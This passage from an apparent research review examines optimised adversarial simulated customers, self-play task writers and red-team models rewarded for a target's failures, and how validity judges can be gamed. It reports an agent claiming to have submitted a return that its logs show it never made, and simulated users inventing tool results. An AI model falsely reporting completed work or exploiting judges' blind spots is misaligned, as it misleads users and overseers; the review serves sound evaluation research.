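| τ-bench retail | gpt-5.6-sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 0.296 | 0.112 |
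| τ-bench airline | gpt-5.4-nano | 9.6% | 10.4% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench airline | kimi-k2.6 | 40.8% | 34.8% | 0.200 | 0.072 |
| τ-bench airline | gemini-3.8-flash | 38.0% | 28.8% | 0.244 | 0.076 |
| MultiWOZ | gpt-5.4-nano | 80.0% | 63.6% | 0.532 | 0.168 |
| MultiWOZ | kimi-k2.6 | 92.4% | 78.4% | 0.820 | 0.384 |
| MultiWOZ | gemini-3.8-flash | 94.0% | 85.6% | 0.916 | 0.620 |

The optimised customers made most agents less reliable. Pass^4 exaggerates the change because it requires repeated success. For gemini-3.8-flash in the shop, it fell by 69%, while the ordinary success rate fell by about a third. The agent's chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts fell less, from 0.788 to 0.668, so most tasks remained possible with the optimised customer. But one success doesn't show that the failed conversations were winnable, because a simulated user can cheat in some conversations and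 behave well in others.

These figures count only conversations that the judges considered valid. Sharma and colleagues discarded the others and repeated the task, up to 15 times, until they had five valid ones. A cheat can therefore lower pass^4 only if the judges miss it.

They also report first-attempt goal alignment, the share of conversations that the judges accept without a retry. For gemini-3.8-flash in the shop, it was 100% with the optimised customers and 96% with the standard one. It would be a mistake to conclude that the optimised customers were fairer. The search had already rejected candidates that these judges disliked, so a high score from the same judges is to be expected. (Two human annotators mostly agreed with the judges' overall verdicts.)

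### Were the optimised customers fair?

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 extract the tactics from the winning instructions, then used a clustering algorithm to group similar tactics into ten kinds. They dropped two that mainly described how to keep a conversation valid, and GPT-5.5 checked every instruction for the other eight. The table gives the share of instructions that use each kind. The last column is this report's own reasoning, based on the test for invalid difficulty in the first section.

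| Tactic | MultiWOZ | τ-bench | Unfair if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal a fact or a later goal only at a certain stage | 48% | 34% | The fact arrives after an action that the agent can't undo |
| Refer to earlier turns instead of repeating a value | 50% | 0% | The earlier turns never contained the value |
| Ask for a ranked or relative option | 36% | 0% | The tools don't show the ranking |
| Press the agent on what it has checked and what it has done | 24% | 8% | No evidence satisfies the customer |
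| Combine several items or actions | 0% | 18% | No real customer would ask for so many |
| Change or withhold intent just before the agent acts | 6% | 14% | The last clear request differs from the goal |
| Order requests so that an early action blocks a later one | 0% | 8% | The agent hears of the later request too late |
| Send fragments or noisy text | 10% | 0% | The agent can't recover the request |

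This list does not include outright impossible demands or abuse, which is somewhat reassuring. But GPT-5.5 read only the instructions, not the conversations they produced, so it would have missed any cases where a planner followed a reasonable instruction badly.

Late disclosure deserves the most suspicion because it is common on both benchmarks and the validity check can miss it. The check requires the user to state or confirm every necessary fact, but not in time for the agent to act on it. Suppose Mei Davis exchanges her chair and then says she also wants to exchange a second item from the same order. The shop allows one exchange per order, so the agent can no longer succeed, even though she has stated every necessary fact. A judge of natural or cooperative behaviour might flag this, but it might also treat the second request as something she had just remembered.

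The best evidence for fairness is that the instructions transfer only weakly to other agents. Instructions optimised against gpt-5.4-nano reduced the pass^4 of gemini-3.8-flash in the shop from 0.320 to 0.184, compared with 0.100 for instructions optimised against gemini-3.8-flash itself. Instructions optimised against either of these two agents had almost no effect on gpt-5.6-sol, whose pass^4 was 0.264 and 0.304, compared with 0.296 with the standard user. A customer who demands a standing desk instead of a chair would defeat all of these agents equally, so the weak transfer suggests that the search mostly didn't find demands of that kind. This result doesn't rule out a subtler cheat that depends on how one agent phrases its questions.

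One of the three printed conversations is the exchange of Mei Davis's chair, described in the first section. In another, also with a shop, a customer wants to return a kettle and a keyboard but keep a pet bed. The agent, kimi-k2.6, confirms the right items and says it has submitted the return, but the log contains only lookups of the account and the orders. The customer later sends several nearly identical questions about the return label, but the failure is clearly the agent's, because it had made the false claim before she sent them.

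The MultiWOZ conversation is harder to judge. A customer books a restaurant for Sunday at noon, then asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" She means a train, which she hasn't mentioned. The agent, gpt-5.4-nano, cancels the Sunday table and books one for Monday at 17:00. An agent that asked what she meant could have succeeded, so the question passes the test for invalid difficulty. But few people would ask for a train that way, and StressSim's design may explain the wording, since the generator writes each message without seeing the conversation. The customer also doesn't object when the agent tells her that her lunch has moved to Monday evening. A real customer probably would, and the agent might then have corrected the mistake.

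### No run without a validity penalty

Sharma and colleagues tested only values of $\beta$ from 2 to 10 in their sensitivity test, and did not run a search without the validity penalty. That search would be the most important experiment for this subject, because comparing it with the normal search would show how often a failure reward leads to cheating and how much of that cheating the penalty prevents.

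That test used MultiWOZ and kimi-k2.6. As $\beta$ went down from 10 to 2, pass^4 fell from 0.420 to 0.340 and first-attempt goal alignment fell from 0.980 to 0.900. The main run, at $\beta = 5$, was between the two, with 0.384 and 0.940 respectively. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a small trade-off, in which a lower penalty gives the search more freedom to make the agent fail but somewhat reduces validity.

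One reason to doubt this interpretation is that the differences are small. The published alignment figures are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests one first attempt for each of the 50 tasks, so the number of valid conversations probably fell from 49 to 45. If validity did not depend on $\beta$, a gap this large would still appear about one time in five.

Second, changing $\beta$ within this range shouldn't change which candidates the search selects. In the published algorithm each candidate is scored on a single conversation. A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one scores $-\beta$ or less. With $\beta$ at 2, 5 or 10, every valid candidate ranks above every invalid one, and the order within each group is the same. The penalty could still have an effect if its size appears in the text that the rewriting model reads, but otherwise the trend is probably noise. (The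 break-even threshold of $s/\beta$ in the theory section assumes a search that averages each candidate over many conversations.)

Setting $\beta$ to zero would remove the penalty but leave the other safeguards in place. The search chooses its parents from valid candidates, and the model that writes the candidates is instructed to keep the customer natural and cooperative. The judge is also prompted to "penalise reward-hacking behaviour", meaning a customer who reveals the necessary facts while avoiding realistic progress. A proper control would remove all of these safeguards and then have people read the failed conversations.

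Sharma and colleagues varied the amount of optimisation, using gemini-3.8-flash in the shop. Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 conversations per task lowered pass^4 from 0.168 to 0.100. Doubling it again to 40 left pass^4 unchanged, but the chance of at least one success in four attempts fell from 0.668 to 0.568. More search thus produced more tasks in which the agent rarely or never succeeded. Goal alignment stayed at 100% throughout. These results could mean that the search found better fair difficulties, or that it found unfair ones the judges don't recognise.

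A simulated user trained with a stronger optimiser might behave worse. *AutoSim* (2026), which tries to make simulated users of a search engine more realistic, found that repeatedly rewriting the prompt did no better than one hand-written prompt, but updating the model's weights did. *AutoSim* optimised for realism rather than for making an agent fail, but its result is still a reason not to assume that a simulated user trained by reinforcement learning would be as well behaved as one whose instructions went through four rounds of rewriting.

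### Comparison with hand-written difficulty

A simulated user can also be difficult without any reward for failure. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, designed four kinds of difficult customer from marketing research and records of real conversations with language models:

- The first asks for services that the agent's tools can't provide, such as a window seat when the train-booking tool has no option for seats.
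- The second wanders off the subject, and complains if the agent ignores the digression.
- The third becomes angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, and stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.
- The fourth sends very short messages, or messages cut off in the middle.

To keep these customers fair, Shim and colleagues use a tracker to record which facts each customer has given. If a message breaks off before a fact, the customer has to send that fact again, and it can't leave until it has said everything necessary. A language model then checks each finished conversation for missing information, and the researchers rerun any that fail.

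Digressions lowered success rates the most, by an average of 29.1% compared with cooperative customers. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, fell from 45.5% to 39.5% on τ-bench. Impatience barely affected this agent (45.1%), but other agents apologised so often that they used up their 30 permitted steps. A better agent could have apologised once and continued with the task, so it seems fair to count these as failures. Combined behaviours were harder still for agents. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 33.8% of τ-bench conversations with customers who were both impatient and talkative.

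Sharma and colleagues used these four customers as a baseline, and one of them reduced pass^4 on MultiWOZ more than StressSim, their optimised customer. This hand-written customer, which requested unavailable services, reduced the pass^4 of gpt-5.4-nano to 0.044, compared with 0.168 for StressSim. The figures were 0.208 and 0.384 for kimi-k2.6, and 0.160 and 0.620 for gemini-3.8-flash. Sharma and colleagues point out that the hand-written customer had lower goal alignment, at 80% with gpt-5.4-nano and 84% with kimi-k2.6. But with gemini-3.8-flash, where its advantage was greatest, its alignment was 98%, against 100% for StressSim. Pass^4 also leaves out the conversations that the judges rejected, so low alignment can't directly explain the hand-written customer's advantage.

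A more likely explanation is that the two simulated customers are under different constraints. Shim and colleagues have a language model add three requests to the customer's private goal. StressSim's search can't do this because it must keep the goal unchanged.

Whether the failures are fair depends on what the customer does after the agent declines. The state check still requires the original booking, so a competent agent passes if the customer accepts that it can't reserve a window seat and takes the train anyway. If she refuses to travel without one, the agent fails because her demand is again impossible to meet.

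The effect is suspiciously large. In the original study, this customer lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on MultiWOZ by 3.4 points, from 92.7% to 89.3%, and the worst affected of the five agents lost 15.4 points. In the experiments of Sharma and colleagues, all three agents lost between 28 and 39 points, including gemini-3.8-flash, which succeeded in 94% of conversations with the standard customer. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in set-up than from newer agents being that much worse at declining a request. The two studies use different selections of tasks and may use different models to play the customer. Sharma and colleagues print no conversation with this customer, so it is unclear whether she accepted a refusal.

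The baselines also show that validity depends on the agent as well as the customer. In the shop, the judges accepted 94% of first attempts by the impatient customer when the agent was kimi-k2.6, but only 46% when it was gpt-5.4-nano. A weak agent makes more mistakes, which give an impatient customer more occasions to repeat herself or obstruct. Discarding the rejected conversations could remove some of the situations where the weak agent does worst.

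### Rewarding realism

Another approach rewards the simulated user for resembling a real one, and the agent's failures appear as a by-product. DIAL, by Ziyi Zhu and colleagues (2025), does this for mental-health support conversations. According to *AutoSim*, DIAL trains the simulated user against a discriminator, a model that tries to tell simulated users from real ones, until the discriminator does little better than guessing. The training also restores some of the variety that imitation learning had removed. *AutoSim* also notes that DIAL found a related bias in how often simulated conversations reach a given outcome.

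This reward doesn't increase just because the agent fails. If the simulated user rejects every offer and real users don't, the discriminator can learn to recognise it as simulated. Phan and colleagues use a different method to avoid rewarding the user for the agent's failures. They train the simulated user on human conversations and on feedback about how well it plays its part, then freeze it before the agent's training begins. This prevents the user from learning to exploit the scoring, but the agent can still learn to exploit the user.

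Simulated users can exploit a reward for realism too. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* reports that several rewards for naturalness produced less natural users than no such reward, because the simulated user optimised a flawed idea of what natural means. The paper's discriminator is given the user's messages and the task, but not the assistant's replies. Such a discriminator would have trouble catching Dai and colleagues' restaurant owner, because an owner who agrees at random can sound natural in every message, and the fault is visible only when those messages are read alongside the agent's.

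## Experiments with task writers and red-team models paid for failures

Sharma and colleagues always ran their search with validity checks, so their results can't show what those checks prevent. Other researchers have removed similar checks in self-play, a kind of training in which one model writes tasks and usually gets more reward when another model, the solver, fails them. A task writer has much the same incentive as a simulated user that seeks failures, because an impossible task can earn as much reward as a hard one. These experiments use programs, theorems and tool calls instead of conversations, and most of the models have fewer than ten billion parameters.

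### Removing the filter on invalid tasks

The experiment by Pu and colleagues is the most useful because it varies the filter and the rewards separately. As described earlier, the writer receives a reward of $1 - s$ for Python programs whose output the solver must predict. The filter admits only programs that run and give the same output twice.

Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver either for the correct output or for agreement, meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. They calculated the writer's reward by comparing the solver's answers either with the program's real output or with the output that the writer claimed. They then repeated the runs in a miniature programming language with 15 operators, where every accepted expression gives exactly one whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy on test problems.

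| Filter | Solver rewarded for | Writer's reward based on | Python | Miniature language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | about 14% | about 53% |
| On | Correct output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Writer's claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Correct output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Correct output | Writer's claim | 0.6% | 58% |
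| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Writer's claim | 0.7% | 18% |

Rewarding the writer for the solver's failures did no visible harm when the tasks were filtered, and the solver became far better at Python. Without the filter, the solver lost nearly all its initial ability, regardless of the rewards. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the tasks matters more than designing the reward.

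Results from the miniature language narrow that conclusion. A solver rewarded for correct outputs stayed near its starting accuracy there without any filter, because the writer could not produce a program with an uncertain output. The filter therefore seems essential mainly where the task format allows questions with no definite answer. Customer service resembles Python in this respect, since ordinary English allows requests with no definite answer, such as Mei Davis demanding a standing desk.

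Rewarding agreement without a filter hurt performance in both languages. In Python, the solver's attempts agreed with each other almost perfectly within about 200 steps, but almost all of them were wrong. A user's verdict has the same weakness, because no fact outside the conversation determines the score.

Measuring the writer's success more accurately didn't help either. In the unfiltered Python runs that rewarded agreement, the solver collapsed sooner when the writer's reward used the real outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this writer produced cleaner programs, which led the solver to a false consensus faster. In the miniature language, however, the run that used real outputs ended with higher accuracy than the one that didn't (38% against 18%), so the effect may not be general.

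They also tested a leaky filter, which let through a fixed share of the invalid programs at random. In these runs, the solver was rewarded for agreement, and the writer's reward was based on its own claims. With 5% of invalid programs getting through, the gap between agreement and correctness during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy only fell from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% getting through, but 0.4% with 40%. Average accuracy on a broader mix of tests was still 32.9% at the 40% leak rate, slightly above its starting value, so anyone who looked only at that average would have missed the collapse.

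The thresholds probably don't transfer to a validity judge that misses some unfair customers, though the result may look reassuring to a developer using one. The leaks were random, so the writer could do nothing to get a particular program admitted. But a judge's mistakes follow patterns, so a simulated user can learn to produce whatever the judge tends to miss.

The results may also vary a good deal between runs. When Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of invalid programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a strict filter throughout. Oddly, letting in invalid programs late reduced accuracy more than letting in the same share from the start.

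These experiments measure how invalid tasks affect a solver, but they provide much less evidence about how often a failure reward produces such tasks. Even with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the writer's programs entered the training data late in the run. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of programs at a suitable difficulty, rather than to cheating.

### Adding validity to the writer's reward

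A filter keeps invalid tasks away from the solver, but it doesn't necessarily make them unprofitable for the writer. Some systems therefore build validity into the writer's reward. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, do this for a mixture of tasks that includes open-ended ones, where no program can check the answer and a judge model scores it instead. Let $\bar{r}$ be the judge's average score for the solver's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $p$ be a penalty that grows with the number of similar tasks in the same batch. For a task in the right format, the writer earns

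$$\max(0,\; 1 - \bar{r} - p)$$

and for anything else it earns $-1 - p$. Chu and colleagues added the penalty and the format check because a reward for difficulty alone may lead to malformed tasks and near-duplicates. They state this as a possibility, not as a measured result.

The format check only tests whether the task is properly marked. An impossible request in good English passes, and if the judge gives every answer a low score, the writer earns a high reward. As another safeguard, J-Zero trains the solver only on the tasks where its scores vary most, which excludes requests that every answer fails equally badly. But this selection happens after the writer is rewarded, so it doesn't discourage the writer from making them. It could also backfire in customer service. Pass-or-fail scores vary most when half the attempts succeed, so this rule would favour a simulated customer who accepts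 good service at random.

J-Zero also keeps retraining its judge on pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. For example, it treats the solver's answer to a task as better than the writer's own, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while two rival methods got worse after two rounds. Chu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the retrained judge. A developer could make similar pairs for a validity judge, for instance by deleting a necessary fact from a fair customer's messages.

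The tasks in *Tool-R0*, by Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), are closer to customer service. Each consists of a user's request, a list of tools and the correct tool call. The writer's reward adds up points for format, validity and difficulty, plus a rating of how well the call answers the request. Programs check three aspects of validity:

- The correct tool is on the list (0.4 points).
- The call includes every required detail (0.4 points).
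- Apart from trivial values such as true or false, each value in the call appears in the request (0.2 points).

The last check tests for withheld information. If the correct call contains a shoe size that the request never mentions, for example, the task loses points.

A task earns the full point for difficulty if the solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of eight attempts. It earns less outside that range, and nothing if every attempt fails, because Acikgoz and colleagues consider such a task probably ambiguous or unsolvable. But adding the points together leaves a loophole. If the writer leaves out a shirt size and the solver guesses it correctly one time in four, the writer loses 0.2 for the missing value but gets the full point for difficulty, which an easy, complete request would not earn. StressSim's validity penalty avoids this problem by ranking every flagged conversation below every valid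 one.

Acikgoz and colleagues partly make up for this with a filter. Before training the solver, they discard tasks on which its answers don't consistently match the writer's, then reduce 10,000 candidates to 2,000.

Their ablations, in which they remove one component at a time, use a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on five tool-use benchmarks was 24.85% before training and 47.84% after training with the full system. The figures for the reduced systems were:

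| Change to Tool-R0 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sudden cut-offs at the edges of the difficulty range | 44.10% |
| No difficulty reward | 43.54% |
| Writer not trained | 41.65% |
| One set of weights for writer and solver | 30.42% |

The only change that removes the validity reward is leaving the writer untrained, which also removes all the writer's other rewards, so the results don't show what the validity reward contributes on its own. The difficulty reward contributes fairly little, since about four-fifths of the improvement remains without it. Dai and colleagues found something similar with their restaurant owners. Pu and colleagues used a single model for both roles in the Python experiment, and the poor result with shared weights suggests that separate models might not have collapsed so completely.

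*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) requires the writer to prove that its task is possible. The writer explores a simulated environment, carries out a task of its own and saves the resulting state as the correct answer. It gets no reward for an invalid proposal. The difficulty reward for a valid task is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and the writer gets bonuses for using varied actions and for dividing the task into subtasks.

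To weaken this grounding, they had the writer invent tasks from a description of the environment without acting in it. Since this left no saved state, the most common final state among the solver's attempts served as the correct answer. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the solver trained on these tasks succeeded in 29.46% of test tasks, compared with 45.83% when the writer had to reach the state itself. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science environment, the figures were 4.80% and 24.70%. The untrained model scored 7.03% there, so training on ungrounded tasks was slightly worse than no training. The comparison changes both the tasks and the answers, so either impossible tasks or wrong answers could have lowered the scores.

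This idea also works well for a customer's private goal. Before Davis says anything, a program with the agent's tools could exchange the blue chair for the black one, and the developer could reject any goal that the program can't reach. A goal of getting the standing desk would fail this check. But the check covers only the goal, and Davis could still demand the desk once the conversation begins.

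Liu, Belli and colleagues also checked whether a bonus for each subtask encouraged the writer to add pointless ones. In AppWorld, the average number of subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training. The researchers traced which of the writer's steps contributed to the final result, and found that a larger share did so with the subtask system than without it.

### Valid tasks that teach little

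A task can pass every validity check and still be a poor one. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a writer to produce theorems and a solver to prove them in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks each proof. Each new theorem was supposed to help the solver prove one of 3,323 target theorems. The writer received no reward for a theorem if all eight attempts to prove it failed or if it was among the easiest 30% of its batch, and $1 - s$ otherwise. Every rewarded theorem was therefore provable. In the full system, a language model called the Guide also rated each theorem for relevance and clarity, and the writer's reward was multiplied by that rating.

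Without the Guide, the writer drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Fewer than 10% of the target theorems had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", but more than 80% of the writer's theorems eventually did, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver got more provable theorems to practise on but proved fewer of the targets. Its eventual success rate, estimated from a fitted curve, was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so the 1.6-point loss is small but probably real.

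This is direct evidence that rewarding a model for a solver's failures can distort the tasks it writes, even when impossible tasks earn nothing. The result closely resembles the customer whose list of conditions keeps growing. Still, an untrained writer did worse than the one that wrote convoluted tasks, because the solver soon learned to solve everything the untrained writer produced.

The drift became obvious only after about 4 million model outputs. StressSim's winning instructions contained no outright impossible demands, but its search used 20 conversations per task, so this is weak evidence about what longer training would produce. The Guide also needed human help. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems and instructed the Guide to penalize the flaws they saw. They expect harder problems to require a Guide that keeps learning. People would probably need to correct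 a validity judge for simulated users in the same way, by repeatedly reading the conversations in which the agent failed.

*CompassPlay* offers a way to measure whether a task is useful instead of just difficult. It calculates the direction in which training on the proposed task would change the solver's parameters, $g_{\text{task}}$, and the direction for a set of reference problems, $g_{\text{ref}}$. The writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

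$$r = \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{task}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

It is close to 1 if both would change the solver in the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Only tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails are eligible.

In an experiment with coding tasks, average accuracy on coding tests was 58.41% with this reward and 56.91% with a difficulty reward. On mathematics tests, it was 50.37% and 47.72%. The gain may have been larger in mathematics because the reference problems were mathematical, but the mathematics results also varied by several points between runs. When the writer received no reward, accuracy on mathematics was 48.03%, so the difficulty reward hadn't helped there, although it had raised accuracy on coding tests by about two points.

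The CompassPlay reward also produced the near copies of reference theorems described earlier. Multiplying it by a measure of novelty kept copies below 0.5% of eligible tasks for most of the run. A writer rewarded only for novelty produced no copies, but its solver proved an average of 7.9 fewer target theorems than one trained with the difficulty reward. When the writer's reward combined both terms, the solver proved 13.6 more than with the difficulty reward. For simulated users, the reference set could be conversations with real customers, and the simulated user would be rewarded for exercising the skills those customers require.

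Training can also narrow the range of tasks. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded a writer for tasks that the solver would complete in one to three of eight attempts. They estimated this with a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, which takes less compute than running the solver. Invalid tasks received a fixed penalty. In one coding experiment, training raised the share of valid tasks from 66.5% to 90.9% and the share in the target range from 10.1% to 20.0%. But the share of tasks about sorting and ordering also rose, from 32% to about 74%. Using the lower of two classifiers' scores only reduced this to 69%.

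The penalty didn't always improve validity. Wolf and colleagues trained a larger model to insert bugs into software projects, then tested it on unfamiliar projects. The share of bugs in the target range doubled to 19.6%, but the share of valid bugs fell from 83.6% to 75.1%. This was a single run, with a penalty of just 0.2 for an invalid bug.

### Red-team models

A red-team model earns a reward when it finds a message that makes a target model break its rules. The message doesn't have to be fair, because a target that misbehaves in response to a bizarre message still has a fault. An agent's failure with a bizarre simulated customer, by contrast, may reveal nothing about the agent. Despite this difference, red-team researchers ran into some of the same problems several years earlier.

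*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a model to generate questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. The questions became repetitive, especially when the researchers weakened a penalty for departing from the original model's style. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added rewards for novelty and a penalty for gibberish. A fairly simple program can detect repetition and gibberish because both are visible in the messages themselves.

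In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) found that a judge model could count an attack as successful even though the target had not broken the policy under test. Their system still removes near-duplicates and limits how far the attacker can drift from its original behaviour, but it also checks the evidence for each reward. It treats an empty reply or an unreadable score as no success and excludes that attempt from training. In one kind of test, the attacker gets no reward if its message lacks the content that the test requires.

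These precautions would also suit simulated users. A rule that excludes technical failures would have discarded the PersuadeGym conversations in which Claude Opus 5 declined to play the user, if the refusals were detected. The check for required content resembles StressSim's check that the customer has conveyed every necessary fact.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The self-play systems get most of their protection from programs. Python runs the code, Lean checks the proof, and Tool-R0 looks for each value in the request. A program can also check some parts of a customer's behaviour, such as whether a goal is reachable or whether an order number appears in the conversation. It can't easily decide whether Davis has a good reason to turn down the eleventh chair, or whether "fine, whatever" counts as confirmation, so a developer has to leave such questions to a person or a language model.

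Even checking a task by running it twice is harder with a simulated customer than with a Python program. A program that gives two different outputs has an obvious defect, but simulated users normally vary from one run to the next, as real customers do. The developer could replay the same conversation up to its last turn and compare only the user's final decision. But a user might reasonably accept a borderline offer in one run and refuse it in another, so a test strict enough to catch random acceptance would also reject some users who are reasonably undecided.

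Another difference is that a task writer, as in the maze experiments, finishes before the solver starts, so one inspection covers every attempt. But Davis can be reasonable for nine turns and withhold her confirmation on the tenth, after the agent has shown that it is about to succeed. The same instruction can also produce a fair conversation with one agent and an unfair one with another, so approving the instruction in advance isn't enough.

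This also makes the solve rate harder to interpret. Eight attempts at one theorem are all attempts at the same task, so if none succeeds, the theorem was consistently too hard. But the task varies somewhat across eight conversations with Davis, so a solve rate of one in four may mean that the agent handles a hard customer well a quarter of the time, or that the customer was fair in only a quarter of the conversations.

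On the other hand, a conversation can fix a defect that would ruin a written task. A solver can't ask the writer what an ambiguous program output means, but an agent can ask Davis which chair she wants, so her vague opening is fair if she answers. Tool-R0's rule that every value must appear in the request would reject her first message, along with those of many real customers who give details only when asked. If applied directly to simulated users, the filters from self-play could therefore be too strict about how a conversation starts and miss later problems.

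## Conversation audits: simulated and human users compared

Simulated users make mistakes even when nobody rewards them for the agent's failures, and training with a failure reward would probably amplify any mistake that usually makes the agent fail. Several research groups have read or graded large numbers of ordinary conversations. Their audits show which mistakes simulated users make before such training, but not how the training would change their behaviour, because the developers of these simulated users never optimised them to make an agent fail.

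### A rare fault and a common one

Jain and Sandhu had seven models each play the customer once in each of 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent every time. The tasks concern telecoms (114), a shop (114), a bank (97) and an airline (50). Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several criteria for each task from the customer's private instruction and the general rules for simulated users. A second model reviewed the criteria, and Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulated user met every criterion that applied.

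Changing the simulated customer moved the agent's average success rate between 64.4% and 79.6%, with a wider range in the shop, from 58.8% to 88.6%. The share of faithful conversations ranged from 59.9% for GPT-5.4-mini to 86.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer who picked whichever of the seven customers made the agent fail most often would end up with GPT-5.4-mini, the least faithful of them. Choosing among seven candidates this way, without training, is a mild version of what a failure reward does. But an unfaithful customer didn't always make the agent fail more often. Qwen3.6-35B was nearly as unfaithful as GPT-5.4-mini, with 61.2% of its conversations faithful, yet the agent succeeded in 77.9% of them overall, the third-highest rate.

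Faithfulness does not reliably predict success because some faults hurt the agent and others hardly affect it. The most common fault, with 480 cases, was premature disclosure, in which the customer volunteers facts before the agent asks. One telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way", followed by his phone number. Goal deviation was much rarer, with 134 cases, and covers customers who stop early, abandon their goal, or accept an outcome that violates or falls short of the instruction.

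Jain and Sandhu estimated the effect of each fault by comparing the agent's success rate with and without it for each pairing of a simulated user with a domain, then averaging the differences. On average, the success rate fell by 51.5 points with goal deviation but only 4.3 points with early disclosure. The median effect of early disclosure was an increase of 3.3 points.

The damage is probably smaller than 51.5 points. The comparison needs at least five conversations on each side, and 134 deviations are too few to cover all 28 pairings, so it must have left some out. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A customer can accept an inadequate outcome only after the agent has offered one, so in some of these conversations the agent made the first mistake. Hard tasks may also confuse both parties.

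Even so, the published figures suggest that a failure reward would favour deviating from the goal over disclosing too early, though nobody has tested this. The agent succeeded in about 74% of conversations, so a customer would earn an average failure reward of 0.26. If the published differences were causal, disclosing too early would raise that to about 0.30, and deviating from the goal would raise it to about 0.77. Deviations occurred in roughly 5% of conversations. If they were spread evenly, about a third of all groups of eight would contain at least one, so a group-relative update would often have a deviation to reinforce. The extra 0.04 for early disclosure would be hard to distinguish from noise.

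Training might even make early disclosure rarer, which would be an improvement. When a customer disclosed too much and the agent succeeded, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average, so it practised less of the work the task was meant to involve. A failure reward could correct this by teaching the customer to wait for the agent's question. But training would then push the customer to withhold the answer as well, because a customer who doesn't answer when asked gets more reward.

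In the telecom tasks, simulated customers have tools for operating a phone, and some reported results that the tools never returned, a fault largely absent from the other domains. Besides the invented change to airplane mode described earlier, one customer wrote that a picture message had gone through ("Oh! It worked!") when the last relevant check had failed. An agent that believes this claim will stop looking for the problem, and will fail if the score depends on the phone's final state. It could ask for another test, but that won't help if the customer invents that result too. Invented results can be found by checking the log of the customer's tool calls. They don't always make the agent fail, since it passed the airplane-mode task.

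Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria, so all of these counts depend on one model's judgement. One of the two researchers checked ten tasks end to end and another 50 criteria or verdicts. The criteria also measure obedience to instructions rather than resemblance to people; a real customer, for example, may well open a call with his name and number.

### Why published error rates run from 2% to 60%

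Other audits give very different impressions of how reliable simulated users are. For *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built the bank tasks, in which an agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents. They sampled two conversations per task, 194 in all, and asked two annotators with customer service experience to label each simulated user message as error-free, harmlessly inconsistent, or containing a task-critical user error, meaning one that can prevent even a correct agent from succeeding. Such errors include invented verification details, contradictory constraints and a change of goal. Only 4 of the 194 conversations contained a task-critical error.

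Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *PIPA*, read 50 airline conversations from τ-bench and compared everything the simulated customer wrote with its instruction. The customer departed from the instruction in 11 of the conversations. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, used a judge model to look for twelve kinds of fault in shop and travel-booking conversations. They report that the simulated customer made at least one fault in about half or more of the agent's successes, depending on the simulated user's design.

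| Audit | Who played the customer | What counts | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Errors that can defeat a correct agent | 2.1% of conversations |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | Any departure from the instruction | 22% of conversations |
| Jain and Sandhu | Seven models | Any failed criterion, including early disclosure | 13.6% to 40.1% of conversations |
| Zheng and colleagues | Open-weight models in five standard designs | Any of twelve faults | 48.1% to 60.6% of the agent's successes |

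Much of the spread comes from how each study defines a fault. Jain and Sandhu also used the bank tasks, and by their criteria between 11.5% and 24.7% of those conversations had a fault, several times the 2.1% in which Shi and colleagues found a critical one. The studies also used different customer models and graders, but a correct agent could probably succeed despite most of the additional faults.

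Fault rates also vary by task and model. Qwen3.6-35B broke at least one criterion in 13.4% of bank conversations and 74.6% of telecom ones. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash was at fault in 6% of conversations and GPT-5.4-mini in 42%. The 22% that Kim and colleagues found for GPT-4o is well within that range.

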